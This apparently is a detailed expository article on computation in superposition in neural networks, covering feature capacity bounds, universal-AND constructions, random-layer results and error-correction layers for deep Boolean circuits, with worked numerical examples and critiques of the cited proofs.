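# Computation in superposition and its capacity limits

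## Storing features and computing with them

Computation in superposition lets one layer of a neural network compute more functions of its input than the layer has neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms that trained networks run. This would be easiest if each neuron represented one recognisable thing, but most neurons in large language models seem to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that networks track many more properties of their input than they have neurons, so the properties share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this sharing in small networks whose contents were known in advance. Later work examines how far the sharing can go when a network has to compute with the properties as well as store them. The answer matters to anyone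 who hopes to list everything a network computes, for instance to check it for dangerous behaviour.

### Neurons, features and interference

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 computes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 on the inputs 3 and 1, and outputs 4. On the inputs 1 and 3, it computes 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and outputs 0. A layer is a set of n neurons that read the same inputs with different weights. Their n outputs are the layer's activations.

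Those n numbers are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog", and most of the theory gives it the value 1 when it is present (active) and 0 when it is absent. Each feature has a direction in the space, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. Suppose a layer has two neurons, French has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and dogs have (−0.8, 0.6). A French text about a dog then gives the activations (−0.2, 1.4). Multiplying these entry by entry with the French direction and adding the products gives 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1, so the text is French. A fixed weighted sum of activations like this is called a read-off. The dog read-off also gives exactly 1, because the two directions are at right angles. Both neurons respond to both features, but Shi, Li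 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this is not superposition, because rotating the axes gives each feature its own neuron.

A plane has no third direction at right angles to the other two, so a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of theirs. Shi and colleagues consider three directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the three read-offs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two stray values are interference, the error that active features add to the read-offs of others because their directions overlap. Superposition means accepting such overlaps to represent more features than there are neurons. In this example, a ReLU after each read-off removes the interference, since both stray values are negative. But when all three features are active, their directions sum to zero. The layer also holds zero when no feature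 is active, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Let m be the number of features and s the largest number active on any one input. The smallest example stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This "antipodal" pair fails only when both features are active. If each is independently active on one input in a hundred, the pair fails on one input in ten thousand. Using the number for the first feature alone and always guessing 0 for the second would fail on one input in a hundred.

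Networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important features, however sparse the data were. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same on dense data, but as the features became sparser it stored more of them, starting with antipodal pairs.

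### How many features fit

Large layers have much more room than the plane suggests, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard proof. Assign each of the m features a direction with n entries, and toss a coin to make each entry +1/√n or −1/√n. Every direction then has length exactly 1. The overlap between two directions is a sum of n terms, each +1/n or −1/n with equal odds. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves an overlap of around 1/√n, or 0.01 when n is 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random terms, puts the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ at 2·exp(−nμ²/2) or less. There are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair does so is at most m²·exp(−nμ²/2). Setting that equal to a tolerated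 failure probability δ gives

n = (2/μ²) · (2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

With overlaps of at most 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, a million features need about 6,400 neurons and a billion need about 9,200. Activations can be negative in this argument, so n strictly counts dimensions rather than neurons. The result is a case of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which any m points can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to log m with the distances between them almost unchanged.

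Even when each pair of features overlaps only slightly, interference from several active features can add up. With s features active, the interference on a read-off can approach sμ. Five active features with overlaps of 0.1 could shift a read-off by 0.5, and then no cutoff separates "present" from "absent". Keeping the total error below ε requires μ = ε/s, so the number of neurons grows as s² log m. For a million features with ten active and ε = 0.25, the formula gives about 103,000 neurons.

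Garg and colleagues also proved that choosing better directions cannot greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Any scheme with linear read-offs that works for every combination of s active features needs at least on the order of (s²/log s)·log(m/s) neurons. Their proof covers schemes that read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it, which can help when stored directions overlap. For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the directions overlap heavily, but the read-off vectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy recover both features perfectly.

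The figure of 103,000 neurons comes from a guarantee that covers every input, including the worst case, in which all the interfering features push a read-off the same way. Usually the pushes partly cancel. Vompa (2026) showed in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that, for a set of active features fixed in advance, random directions work with probability at least 1 − δ once n reaches (2s/ε²)·ln(2m/δ), if the activations carry no other noise. This bound grows with s instead of s², and with it the same million features need about 6,100 neurons.

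Most results in this area are growth rates of this kind. O(log m) means at most some constant times log m once m is large, and Ω marks a lower bound in the same sense. Õ also drops powers of the logarithm, which can be large. For example, a width of 5√m·(ln m)² counts as Õ(√m), but when m is a million, √m is 1,000 and the full expression is about 954,000.

### From storing to computing

Stored features are useful only if a later layer can compute with them. Garg and colleagues note that a following layer of ordinary size has far fewer neurons than there are stored features, so it cannot use a separate neuron to read each one. It also has to compute new features, such as whether a text is in French *and* mentions a dog. Storing m′ new features takes on the order of log m′ neurons, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing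 them takes at least about √m′ neurons for broad families of tasks. For a million new features, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

Computing with features is a different problem from storing them. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, observes that the toy networks in the storage experiments compress sparse variables and read them out again, which does not explain how to calculate with the variables while they stay compressed.

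Elhage and colleagues took a first step towards computing in superposition by training networks to output the absolute value |x| of each input x. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. An obvious design uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −0.7, the neurons output 0 and 0.7, which sum to 0.7. A network with six neurons for three features learned this design. They then trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 features, where the obvious design would cover only 20. On dense data, each neuron served a single feature. On sufficiently sparse data, the neurons served several features each, and the network represented more features than it had neurons.

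In one of these networks, with only a little sharing, the researchers traced how it worked. Many neurons followed the obvious design, but some took part in a lopsided arrangement. A neuron of this sort might have input weights 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights ½ and 2 for the same two. It computes A = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then sends ½A to the first output and 2A to the second. The weights multiply out to give each feature its proper value:

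| Input | A | Sent to output 1 | Sent to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |

The first feature causes a large error in the second output, while the second feature causes only a small error in the first. Another neuron cancels the large error. It fires when x₁ is positive and has a strongly negative weight to the second output. If it contributes −5, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which its ReLU turns into the correct 0. The correction fails when both features are active. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the second output receives 5 − 5 = 0 when it should be 1. In sparse data, the two features are rarely active together. This simplified version uses two neurons for a computation that would take two anyway, so it saves neurons only if the cancelling neuron is also used for other computations.

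The experiment is suggestive evidence for computation in superposition, but it is small. Each feature's importance in training was 0.8 times that of the one before, so the fortieth counted for about 0.02% as much as the first, and errors on the later features had almost no effect on the training loss. The inputs were also uncompressed, with one number per feature, so features had to share neurons only in the hidden layer. And the researchers could not use the training loss to measure how much computation this sharing made possible, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

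### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

Measuring how much a layer computes requires a rule for when a feature counts as present in the activations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three such rules. In what follows, a(x) is the layer's activations on input x, f(x) is the feature's value, and r is a read-off vector.

The loosest criterion is linear separability, which requires a vector r for which r·a(x) is larger on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. A hyperplane then divides the two groups. The gap can be arbitrarily small, so read-offs of 0.500 when the feature is absent and 0.501 when it is present would pass. This makes separable features hard to compute with, and in some cases no further layer can make even the AND of two of them linearly separable.

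ε-linear representation asks for much more. For every feature and every admissible input, |r·a(x) − f(x)| must be less than ε. With ε = 0.1, an absent feature always reads between −0.1 and 0.1 and a present one between 0.9 and 1.1.

The remaining notion, ReLU-linear representation, matches the way Elhage and colleagues trained their networks. Each read-off passes through a ReLU, and the length of the vector of errors across all the features only has to average less than ε over inputs.

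The choice of definition matters a lot for the antipodal pair. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the pair's mean error is about 0.00014, so it is ReLU-linear to high accuracy. But if both features can be active together, the pair is not linearly separable, because the activation is the same when both are active as when neither is. Any read-off must therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of those cases. ε-linearity also doesn't guarantee a small average error over all features together, since a million read-offs that are each off by 0.1 can give an error vector of length 100.

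Hänni and colleagues base their theory on ε-linear representation and use it to define computing. A layer computes m′ features if, after its ReLU, a fixed read-off recovers each of them to within ε on every input with at most s active features. If m′ is larger than n, the layer computes in superposition. The absolute-value network does not meet this standard, because it was trained for low average error, which does not guarantee low error on every input.

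## Computing the AND of every pair of features in one layer

The usual test task for computation in superposition is the universal AND. The input has m features, at most s of them active, and a single layer has to make the AND of every pair readable to within ε. The forum post *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* introduced the task, and Hänni and colleagues expanded part of the post into their paper. The post's example is an image network that recognises cars by combining "wheels at the bottom" with "windows at the top". The task is general because adding and subtracting ANDs gives every other Boolean function. For example, x XOR y, which is true when exactly one of x and y is true, equals x + y − 2(x AND y).

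A linear function of the inputs gives a rough AND. The sum (x + y)/2 − ¼ is −0.25 when neither feature is active, 0.25 when one is and 0.75 when both are, so it is always off by 0.25. No weighted sum plus a constant has a smaller worst-case error. For any such function, the outputs for "only x" and "only y" have the same total as the outputs for "neither" and "both", but the correct totals are 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The four errors must account for this difference of 1, so at least one output is wrong by 0.25 or more.

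Errors of this size make further calculations unreliable. Suppose a network must compute (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄). Adding the two linear approximations gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2. This equals 0.5 both when only x₁ and x₂ are active, where the correct value is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are active, where the correct value is 0.

A single ReLU neuron computes the AND of two binary features x and y without error, since ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m features. That is 499,500 neurons for a thousand features and about 500 billion for a million.

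With one neuron per pair, the layer can store its input features in far fewer dimensions than there are features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions m features need if a separate threshold unit, which outputs 1 when its weighted sum exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise, reads each AND. For a million features with ten active, its leading-order formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on the cutoff and on how strictly one counts errors. The layer still needs about 500 billion threshold units, one for each pair.

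### Sharing neurons between pairs

The universal AND construction uses each neuron for many pairs, so it needs fewer neurons. Each feature has weight 1 into a given neuron with probability p, and weight 0 otherwise, so each neuron receives a random subset of the features. Every bias is −1, so a neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if none is active. To read off the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

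A neuron whose subset includes "is in French", "mentions a dog" and "is a recipe" correctly outputs 1 on a French text about a dog. It also outputs 1 on a French recipe that doesn't mention a dog, which is an error for the French-and-dog pair. Most other neurons whose subsets include both French and dog lack "is a recipe", so they output 0 on that recipe and the average over all these neurons stays low.

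The size of the error depends on how many members of the pair are active. If both are, they add 2 to the input of each shared neuron and the bias subtracts 1. Each of the other s − 2 active features adds 1 if it is in the neuron's subset, which happens with probability p, so the mean reading is 1 + (s − 2)p. If one member is active, the bias cancels its contribution, and each of the other s − 1 active features adds an error of 1 if it is in the subset, so the mean reading is (s − 1)p. If neither is active, the neuron outputs 0 unless its subset contains at least two of the s active features. The mean reading is then sp − 1 + (1 − p)^s, or roughly s²p²/2 when sp is small.

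All of these errors push the reading up, and the largest false readings come from pairs with one active member. A small p reduces them, but a pair shares np² neurons on average, so if p is too small, some pairs share none and can't be read. An unsigned set of notes on the construction, *Computation in Superposition*, gives the chance that a given pair shares no neuron as about exp(−np²). With about m²/2 pairs, np² has to exceed 2 ln m for every pair to share at least one.

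### A worked example

Let m = 1,000, s = 3, n = 2,000 and p = 0.1. Each neuron's subset holds about 100 features, and each pair shares about 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 neurons, comfortably above 2 ln m ≈ 13.8. The layer has 250 times fewer neurons than there are pairs. With exactly three features active, the readings are:

| Active members of the pair | Mean reading | In this example | Standard deviation (20 shared neurons) |
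|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | sp − 1 + (1 − p)^s | 0.3 − 1 + 0.729 = 0.029 | 0.04 |
| One | (s − 1)p | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Both | 1 + (s − 2)p | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.07 |

The mean readings are well separated, but there are so many pairs that the spread around the means produces false positives. Suppose a reading of 0.5 or more counts as "both active". For a pair with one active member and 20 shared neurons, the two other active features have 40 chances to appear in those neurons' subsets, each with probability 0.1. The reading reaches 0.5 if they appear at least ten times, which has a probability of 0.5%. Pairs share anything from about 11 to 29 neurons, and averaging over this raises the probability to 0.6%. Each input has 3 × 997 = 2,991 pairs with exactly one active member, so about 18 of them are wrongly counted as "both active", alongside the three pairs that really are. The 496,506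 pairs with no active member add about one more false positive for every two inputs.

A higher cutoff removes nearly all of these false positives. When both features in a pair are active, every neuron they share outputs at least 1, so the pair's reading is never below 1. With the cutoff at 1, a false positive occurs on only about one input in 300. Inactive pairs vastly outnumber active ones, so they need more of the safety margin, which is also why an optimised cutoff helps in the calculations by Li and colleagues. But a cutoff is a nonlinear step, so applying one to every pair again requires one unit per pair. A later neuron that adds up several raw readings also adds up their errors.

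The alternative is to add neurons. With n = 10,000 and the same p, each pair shares about 100 neurons, and readings of 0.5 or more for inactive pairs occur on fewer than one input in ten thousand. There are still 50 times fewer neurons than pairs. However, the mean error for pairs with one active member stays at 0.2, because it depends on p, not n. Reducing it below 0.1 would require p < 0.05, and keeping the same number of neurons per pair would then take four times as many neurons.

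### How the width grows

Hänni and colleagues prove a theorem about this design by setting p = log² m/√n, which shrinks as the layer grows. The two features in each pair then share about log⁴ m neurons, and the mean error falls in proportion to 1/√n. For any fixed s and ε and large enough m, a layer of O(log⁸ m/ε²) neurons represents every pairwise AND to within ε on every input with at most s active features. The number of neurons therefore grows more slowly than any power of m, although the number of ANDs grows as m². This version of the theorem assumes that the inputs are not in superposition, so each feature arrives as a separate number.

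At practical sizes, the logarithmic factor cancels the saving. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Dividing by ε² with ε = 0.25 gives 4 × 10¹¹ neurons, only slightly fewer than the 5 × 10¹¹ of the one-per-pair design. For a thousand features, log⁸ m is about 10⁸, some 200 times the number of pairs. The worked example used far fewer neurons than this formula requires, though it works only for most inputs and with a generous ε. The proof also seems to need a smaller power than the eighth. When s is fixed, it bounds the error in each of the three cases by at most a multiple of log² m/√n, which would lead to a width of log⁴ m/ε².

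Even without the theorem's generous margins, the construction may not fit real networks. The unsigned notes apply it to figures that Anthropic reported for a small language model: about 4,000 features (m), 500 neurons (n), and 10 to 20 features active at once (s). Keeping interference low requires p well below 1/s, which is 0.05 to 0.1. Ensuring that every pair of features shares a neuron requires p above √(2 ln m/n), which is 0.18, so no value of p does both. At p = 0.03, only 36% of pairs share a neuron. The original post predicts that if real networks do something like this, their version will differ in important ways to keep errors low at finite size.

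### When the inputs are themselves in superposition

In a deep network, most layers receive inputs that earlier layers have already put in superposition. The same design still works if each neuron's input weights are the sum of the directions of the features in its subset, so that it reads off those features.

The layer needs more neurons because active features outside a neuron's subset now affect its input. With random directions in n dimensions, each active feature shifts the read-off of every other feature by around 1/√n. A neuron with pm features in its subset adds up pm of these shifts, which have random signs, so each active feature outside the subset contributes a total of around √(pm/n). In the original design it contributes exactly 0. Once this total approaches 1, neurons fire even when none of their own features is active. With a million features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, the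 total is about 3.2, which would be large enough to hide the signal.

Making p smaller helps only until pairs stop sharing neurons, at around p = 1/√n. At that point, the condition pm < n becomes m < n^(3/2). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the layer therefore needs about m^(2/3) neurons, or 10,000 for a million features. The post reaches the same limit.

The paper gives two widths for this case. The abstract gives Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons as enough for the universal AND with inputs in superposition. Theorem 2, which covers the same task, gives Õ(√m/ε²), or 1,000/ε² for a million features before logarithmic factors. Its short proof converts the random-subset design as described here and attributes the √m to careful tracking of the error terms, but omits the steps. The abstract's m^(2/3) matches the noise calculation above, which is the simplest single-layer argument, and also appears in Theorem 8,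 on circuits with many layers.

Both figures are below the lower bound that Adler and Shavit proved, which is about √m′ neurons for m′ new features. Computing every pair makes m′ about m²/2, so the bound is about 0.7m neurons. The results don't contradict the bound, because it applies to a network design that must be able to produce any chosen list of ANDs in any chosen order, while the universal AND is a single fixed task. Shi and colleagues make this point and warn against ranking the published widths as if they were all for the same task.

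### Random layers already compute every AND

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features without designed or trained input weights. If those weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and the biases are all zero, then once the layer has on the order of 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors, every pairwise AND can almost certainly be read from it to within ε, with only the read-off depending on the pair.

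The read-off for features x and y adds a neuron's output if its weights for x and y have the same sign, and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. Four neurons are enough to show why this gives an AND. If their weights for (x, y) are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the read-off adds the first two outputs and subtracts the last two.

| Active | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Same sign minus opposite sign |
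|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Halving the last column gives the AND. When only x is active, y's weight has no effect on any output and is as likely to match the sign of x's weight as not, so the positive and negative contributions cancel. When both are active, same-sign weights reinforce each other and opposite-sign weights cancel before the ReLU, so the contributions no longer balance.

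Other active features add a background amount z to each neuron's input. If z were the same for all four neurons, the last column would still be 0 in the first three rows, and in the fourth it would be 2 − |z|, or 0 once |z| passes 2. A strongly positive z keeps all four neurons on, where they behave linearly and their contributions cancel, while a strongly negative z switches them all off. The AND signal therefore comes only from neurons close to their switching point.

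In a real random layer, each neuron has its own z, so the cancellation is only approximate and the read-off must average over many neurons. The background has a typical size of √s, so roughly a fraction 1/√s of neurons carry signal, while the noise per neuron grows as √s. Averaged over n neurons, the error is about s/√n. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) estimates the same growth for layers in which every neuron uses every input. The paper's appendix states a smaller error, √(s/n), but its proof seems to omit a factor of √s when it rescales the read-off. This factor makes no difference when s is fixed, as in the theorem.

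The strength of the signal depends on the size of the background, which depends on how many features are active. A read-off scaled to give 1 when three features are active would give a different value when ten are. The detailed proof therefore assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length. When they don't, the researchers add a small network that brings them to a common length, which increases the total depth from one layer to three.

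This design handles superposed inputs far better than the random-subset design, which needs most weights to be exactly zero. Overlapping feature directions make those weights nonzero, but a random layer doesn't need zero weights. Each feature direction passes through the random weights and produces its own random pattern across the neurons, almost unrelated to the patterns of the others, and inactive features contribute nothing. By a corollary in the paper, a layer with n inputs and n neurons can represent all pairwise ANDs of m superposed features with an error of about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, even when m is n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. So neither √m nor m^(2/3) is a lower bound on the number of neurons this task needs.

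The idea for the proof came from networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. For features that are 0 or 1, the AND is the product, and squaring gives products because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The post shows that n squaring neurons can compute every product of two coordinates of a vector with √n entries, and that those products are enough to read off the AND of any two features stored in that vector, even when the number of features is exponential in √n. The post's ReLU construction handled only about n^(3/2) superposed features, and the post listed the gap as an open problem. The random-layer result closes much of that gap.

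Random weights also do well in experiments. Newgas trained a ReLU layer and its read-offs together on the universal AND, with 100 features, three active, and 1,000 neurons. Each neuron ended up with a substantial weight for every feature, unlike in the random-subset design, and the weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. The read-offs followed the sign pattern above. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, the forum version of this work, Newgas also froze a random first layer and trained just the read-offs, which raised the loss by only a constant factor.

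Newgas explains the preference for dense weights by comparing the variance of the readings. In the random-subset design, the variance is proportional to s/(np), since each reading averages only np² neurons. For dense weights it is proportional to s²/n, because every neuron contributes to every reading. At the theorem's value of p = log² m/√n, dense weights have the smaller variance as long as s is well below √n/log² m. Subsets keep each neuron's own error small, which made the proof manageable, but they lose most of the benefit of averaging.

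The theorem guarantees that suitable read-offs exist, and its proof builds them from the layer's weights. Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that training, or a probe fitted to a limited sample of data, will find them. But an AND can be readable in a network that never uses it, so a successful probe is weaker evidence that the network uses the AND.

### ANDs of more than two features

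To compute ANDs of q features, the random-subset design needs a bias of −(q − 1), so that a neuron fires only when at least q features in its subset are active. It also needs a larger p, because a group of q features shares only npᵠ neurons. Hänni and colleagues use p = log² m/n^(1/q).

In the worked example with p = 0.1, a group of three features would share only two neurons on average. Getting back to 20 shared neurons takes n = 20,000, and that layer would cover 166 million triples, about 8,300 per neuron. When three features are active, the readout for their triple is exactly 1 because no other active features interfere. The readout for a triple containing two of them is 0.1 on average.

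Each additional feature in the AND multiplies the number of neurons needed by 1/p, which is ten here. The paper's lemma gives a width of order q/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, which seems to understate the width needed at small ε. Keeping the mean error below ε requires p below about ε/s, and keeping npᵠ above a few times log m then requires n to be at least about (s/ε)ᵠ log m. This agrees with the lemma for q = 2 and fixed s, but for q = 4 and ε = 0.1 it is about a hundred times larger, even before counting s.

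The post also describes how to read ANDs of more than two features from neurons with the original bias of −1. For three features, the readout sums the average activations of the neurons shared by each pair, then subtracts the average over neurons shared by all three. If all three features are active, each pair average is 1 and the triple average is 2, giving 3 − 2 = 1. If only two are active, one pair average is 1, the other two are 0, and the triple average is 1, giving 0. The same neurons can then compute ANDs of several sizes, provided p is large enough for the largest groups to share neurons.

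### Shallow circuits in a single layer

ANDs of several sizes are enough for any small Boolean function. For example, the XOR of three features, which is true when an odd number of them are active, is

x + y + z − 2(xy + xz + yz) + 4xyz,

where each product is an AND. With two features active, this gives 2 − 2 = 0, and with all three it gives 3 − 6 + 4 = 1.

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, each taking at most two inputs, arranged in layers. After L layers, an output can depend on at most 2ᴸ of the original features, so it is a weighted sum of ANDs of up to 2ᴸ features. Hänni and colleagues use this to compute a whole shallow circuit in one layer. They place 2ᴸ − 1 blocks of neurons side by side, one for each size of AND from 2 to 2ᴸ, and read every output from the combined layer. They state a total width of Õ(√m) for a circuit with m features per layer, fixed depth and few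 active features, even when the inputs are in superposition.

The Õ omits a factor that grows very fast with depth. A circuit three layers deep needs ANDs of up to eight features. If one of its outputs is the XOR of eight features, the absolute values of the weights in the sum add up to 3,280. In the worst case, where no errors cancel, each AND would have to be accurate to within about 1/6,560 to keep the output's error below 0.5. Each extra layer of the circuit squares the number of possible combinations of inputs. One wide layer is therefore practical only for very shallow circuits, and deeper ones need a network that computes a few ANDs at a time and corrects the errors as it goes.

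## Deep Boolean circuits and error correction between layers

The natural way to compute a deep circuit is to give each circuit layer its own network layer, with the ANDs read from one layer serving as inputs to the next. But every read-off contains some error, which the next layer processes along with the signal.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1) for two active features that both have the value 1.01 instead of 1. The output is 1.02. Two such outputs feeding the same kind of neuron in the next layer give 1.04, and after six layers the error is 0.64. If the two values are 0.99 instead, the output shrinks to 0.36 over the same six layers. An output that should be 0 can also drift, since inputs of 1.01 and 0.01 give 0.02, which can grow to 0.64 by the sixth layer. At that point, an output that should be 0 can be larger than one that should be 1.

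Superposition makes the error grow faster, because each layer adds its own interference. With 0.01 of new interference per layer, the error passes 0.6 after five layers. If the errors are independent and vary in sign, they grow by a factor of about √2 per layer rather than 2, but this only delays the failure to about the eleventh layer. Constructions that fit many small networks into one large one face a similar build-up of noise. Hänni and colleagues shrink the errors by inserting an extra layer after each step of the circuit.

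### Why later layers need a margin

A later layer can remove an error only if a clear gap separates the readings for "present" from those for "absent". Linear separability doesn't guarantee a gap. Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with points (x₁, x₂) in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on each axis. One feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₂ > 0, so each is linearly separable. But (0.001, 0.5) and (−0.001, 0.5) are almost the same point, and their AND is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. A layer with fixed weights can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so some pairs of points like these give nearly equal outputs. No layer can therefore represent the AND ε-linearly with ε below one half.

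Their Theorem 9 makes the stronger claim that no layer can make the AND linearly separable. The printed example doesn't show this, because the difference ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 1 + min(x₁, x₂), which exceeds 1 exactly when both features are present. The theorem holds in an edge case, where the second feature also counts as present at x₂ = 0 but the first is still absent at x₁ = 0. Any continuous read-off must then equal the cutoff at some true points and some false ones. For deep circuits, the main problem is the lack of a gap. At the two nearby points the difference is 1.001 and 0.999, and interference of just over a thousandth can swap them.

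ε-linear features do have a gap, and Theorem 10 states that they compose. The proof sketch reads each feature with one neuron and adds the two outputs. If each read-off is within ε of its true value, the sum S is within 2ε of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the features are present. The linear approximation to the AND described earlier, S/2 − ¼, is then accurate to within ¼ + ε, and S/2 + ¼ gives the OR equally well. (The constants printed in the sketch, which don't halve the sum, allow errors of ¾ or more.)

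Hänni and colleagues leave it to the reader to find a wider layer that avoids this loss. One such layer computes 3·ReLU(S − 4/3) − 3·ReLU(S − 5/3), which is 0 when S is below 4/3 and 1 when S is above 5/3. Readings of 1.1 and 0.1 sum to 1.2 and give 0, while two readings of 0.9 sum to 1.8 and give 1. The AND is exact for any ε below 1/6. But this takes two neurons per gate, and a correction layer in superposition has to do something similar with far fewer neurons than features.

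### The correction layer

Lemma 7 states that such a layer exists, and Theorem 21 in the appendix constructs it. Each feature gets a new random code over the n neurons, in which each entry is +1 or −1 with probability p = 1/√(ns) and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 neurons and four active features, p is 0.005, so each feature uses about 50 neurons.

Each neuron adds up, with their signs, the old read-offs of all the features that have an entry on it. Without errors, the total would be a whole number, usually 0 because few features are active. With errors, it might be 0.12 or −0.94. The layer then rounds the total with a staircase function built from steps of the form 3·ReLU(t − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(t − 2/3). Each step climbs from 0 to 1 as t goes from 1/3 to 2/3 and is flat elsewhere, so any total within 1/3 of a whole number moves to that number exactly. Four steps cover the range from −2 to 2, so each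 neuron here stands for eight ReLUs, a constant factor that the growth rates leave out.

Rounding erases the old errors completely. A feature is then read by averaging its neurons, about 50 of them, after flipping the sign of those where its entry is −1. New interference arises only where codes overlap. In the example, an inactive feature shares about one neuron with the four active ones, and a shared neuron shifts its reading by 1/50, or 0.02. Two active features can also share a neuron, so the staircase extends to ±2. Three active features with the same sign on one neuron would exceed that range, but this happens on only about one input in 800.

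In general, the layer reduces the error to about √(s/n), up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the incoming error is small enough to round away. Small disturbances to the input leave the output unchanged because the steps are flat. Language models show similar plateaus, which *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) links to error correction. However, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) leaves open whether similar correction layers appear in deeper trained networks.

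### Why the layer stops at about n^(3/2) features

Rounding works only while the combined error on a neuron stays below 1/3. A neuron reads mp features, and their errors have random signs, as they do when the random-subset design reads superposed inputs. Errors of size ε therefore add up to about ε√(mp). The more features there are, the smaller each error has to be. For 10,000 neurons and one active feature, leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are:

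| Features (m) | Features read by each neuron | Largest error the layer can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

But Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, proved that when features far outnumber neurons, any linear read-off has a worst-case error of at least about 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. Choosing better feature directions would hardly help, since random ones already come within 0.05% of the lowest possible average interference. The layer can therefore correct the unavoidable error only up to about n^(3/2) features, or a million here.

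Changing the number of neurons per feature doesn't raise this limit. With shorter codes, each neuron reads fewer features, but a shared neuron shifts the reading by more. Longer codes make each neuron read more features without reducing the interference any further. For fixed s, codes of about √n neurons are the best compromise. Because of the floor, the layer can only return the error to a fixed level, not keep reducing it by a constant factor as the wording of Lemma 7 might suggest.

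The constants left out of n^(3/2) lower the limit substantially. In the example with 10,000 neurons and four active features, typical read-off errors are 0.02. With a million features, each neuron would read 5,000 of them, and their errors would add up to about 0.02 × √5,000 ≈ 1.4, far above 1/3. For nearly every neuron to round correctly, the typical total error must be at most about 0.07, which allows only about 2,500 features, fewer than there are neurons. Each reading averages 50 neurons, so the layer can tolerate some wrong roundings, but a rough calculation still puts the limit near 10,000 features, or about one per neuron. With a million neurons, the limit for nearly every neuron to round correctly is about 2.5 million features, compared with a billion for n^(3/2).

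The limit holds only for this kind of correction. Adler and Shavit's construction, which applies an exact threshold to each output between layers, far exceeds n^(3/2).

### Computing only the gates that a circuit needs

The universal AND is poorly suited to deep circuits because the number of active outputs grows very quickly with depth. Li and colleagues point out that a later layer has to store the outputs it reads, and s active features produce s(s − 1)/2 active ANDs. Ten active features give 45 active ANDs after one layer, 990 after two, and 489,555 after three. Hänni and colleagues therefore consider circuits in which no layer has more than s active features. Their appendix describes a targeted AND layer that computes only about m chosen ANDs. Other gates are sums of these ANDs and the inputs.

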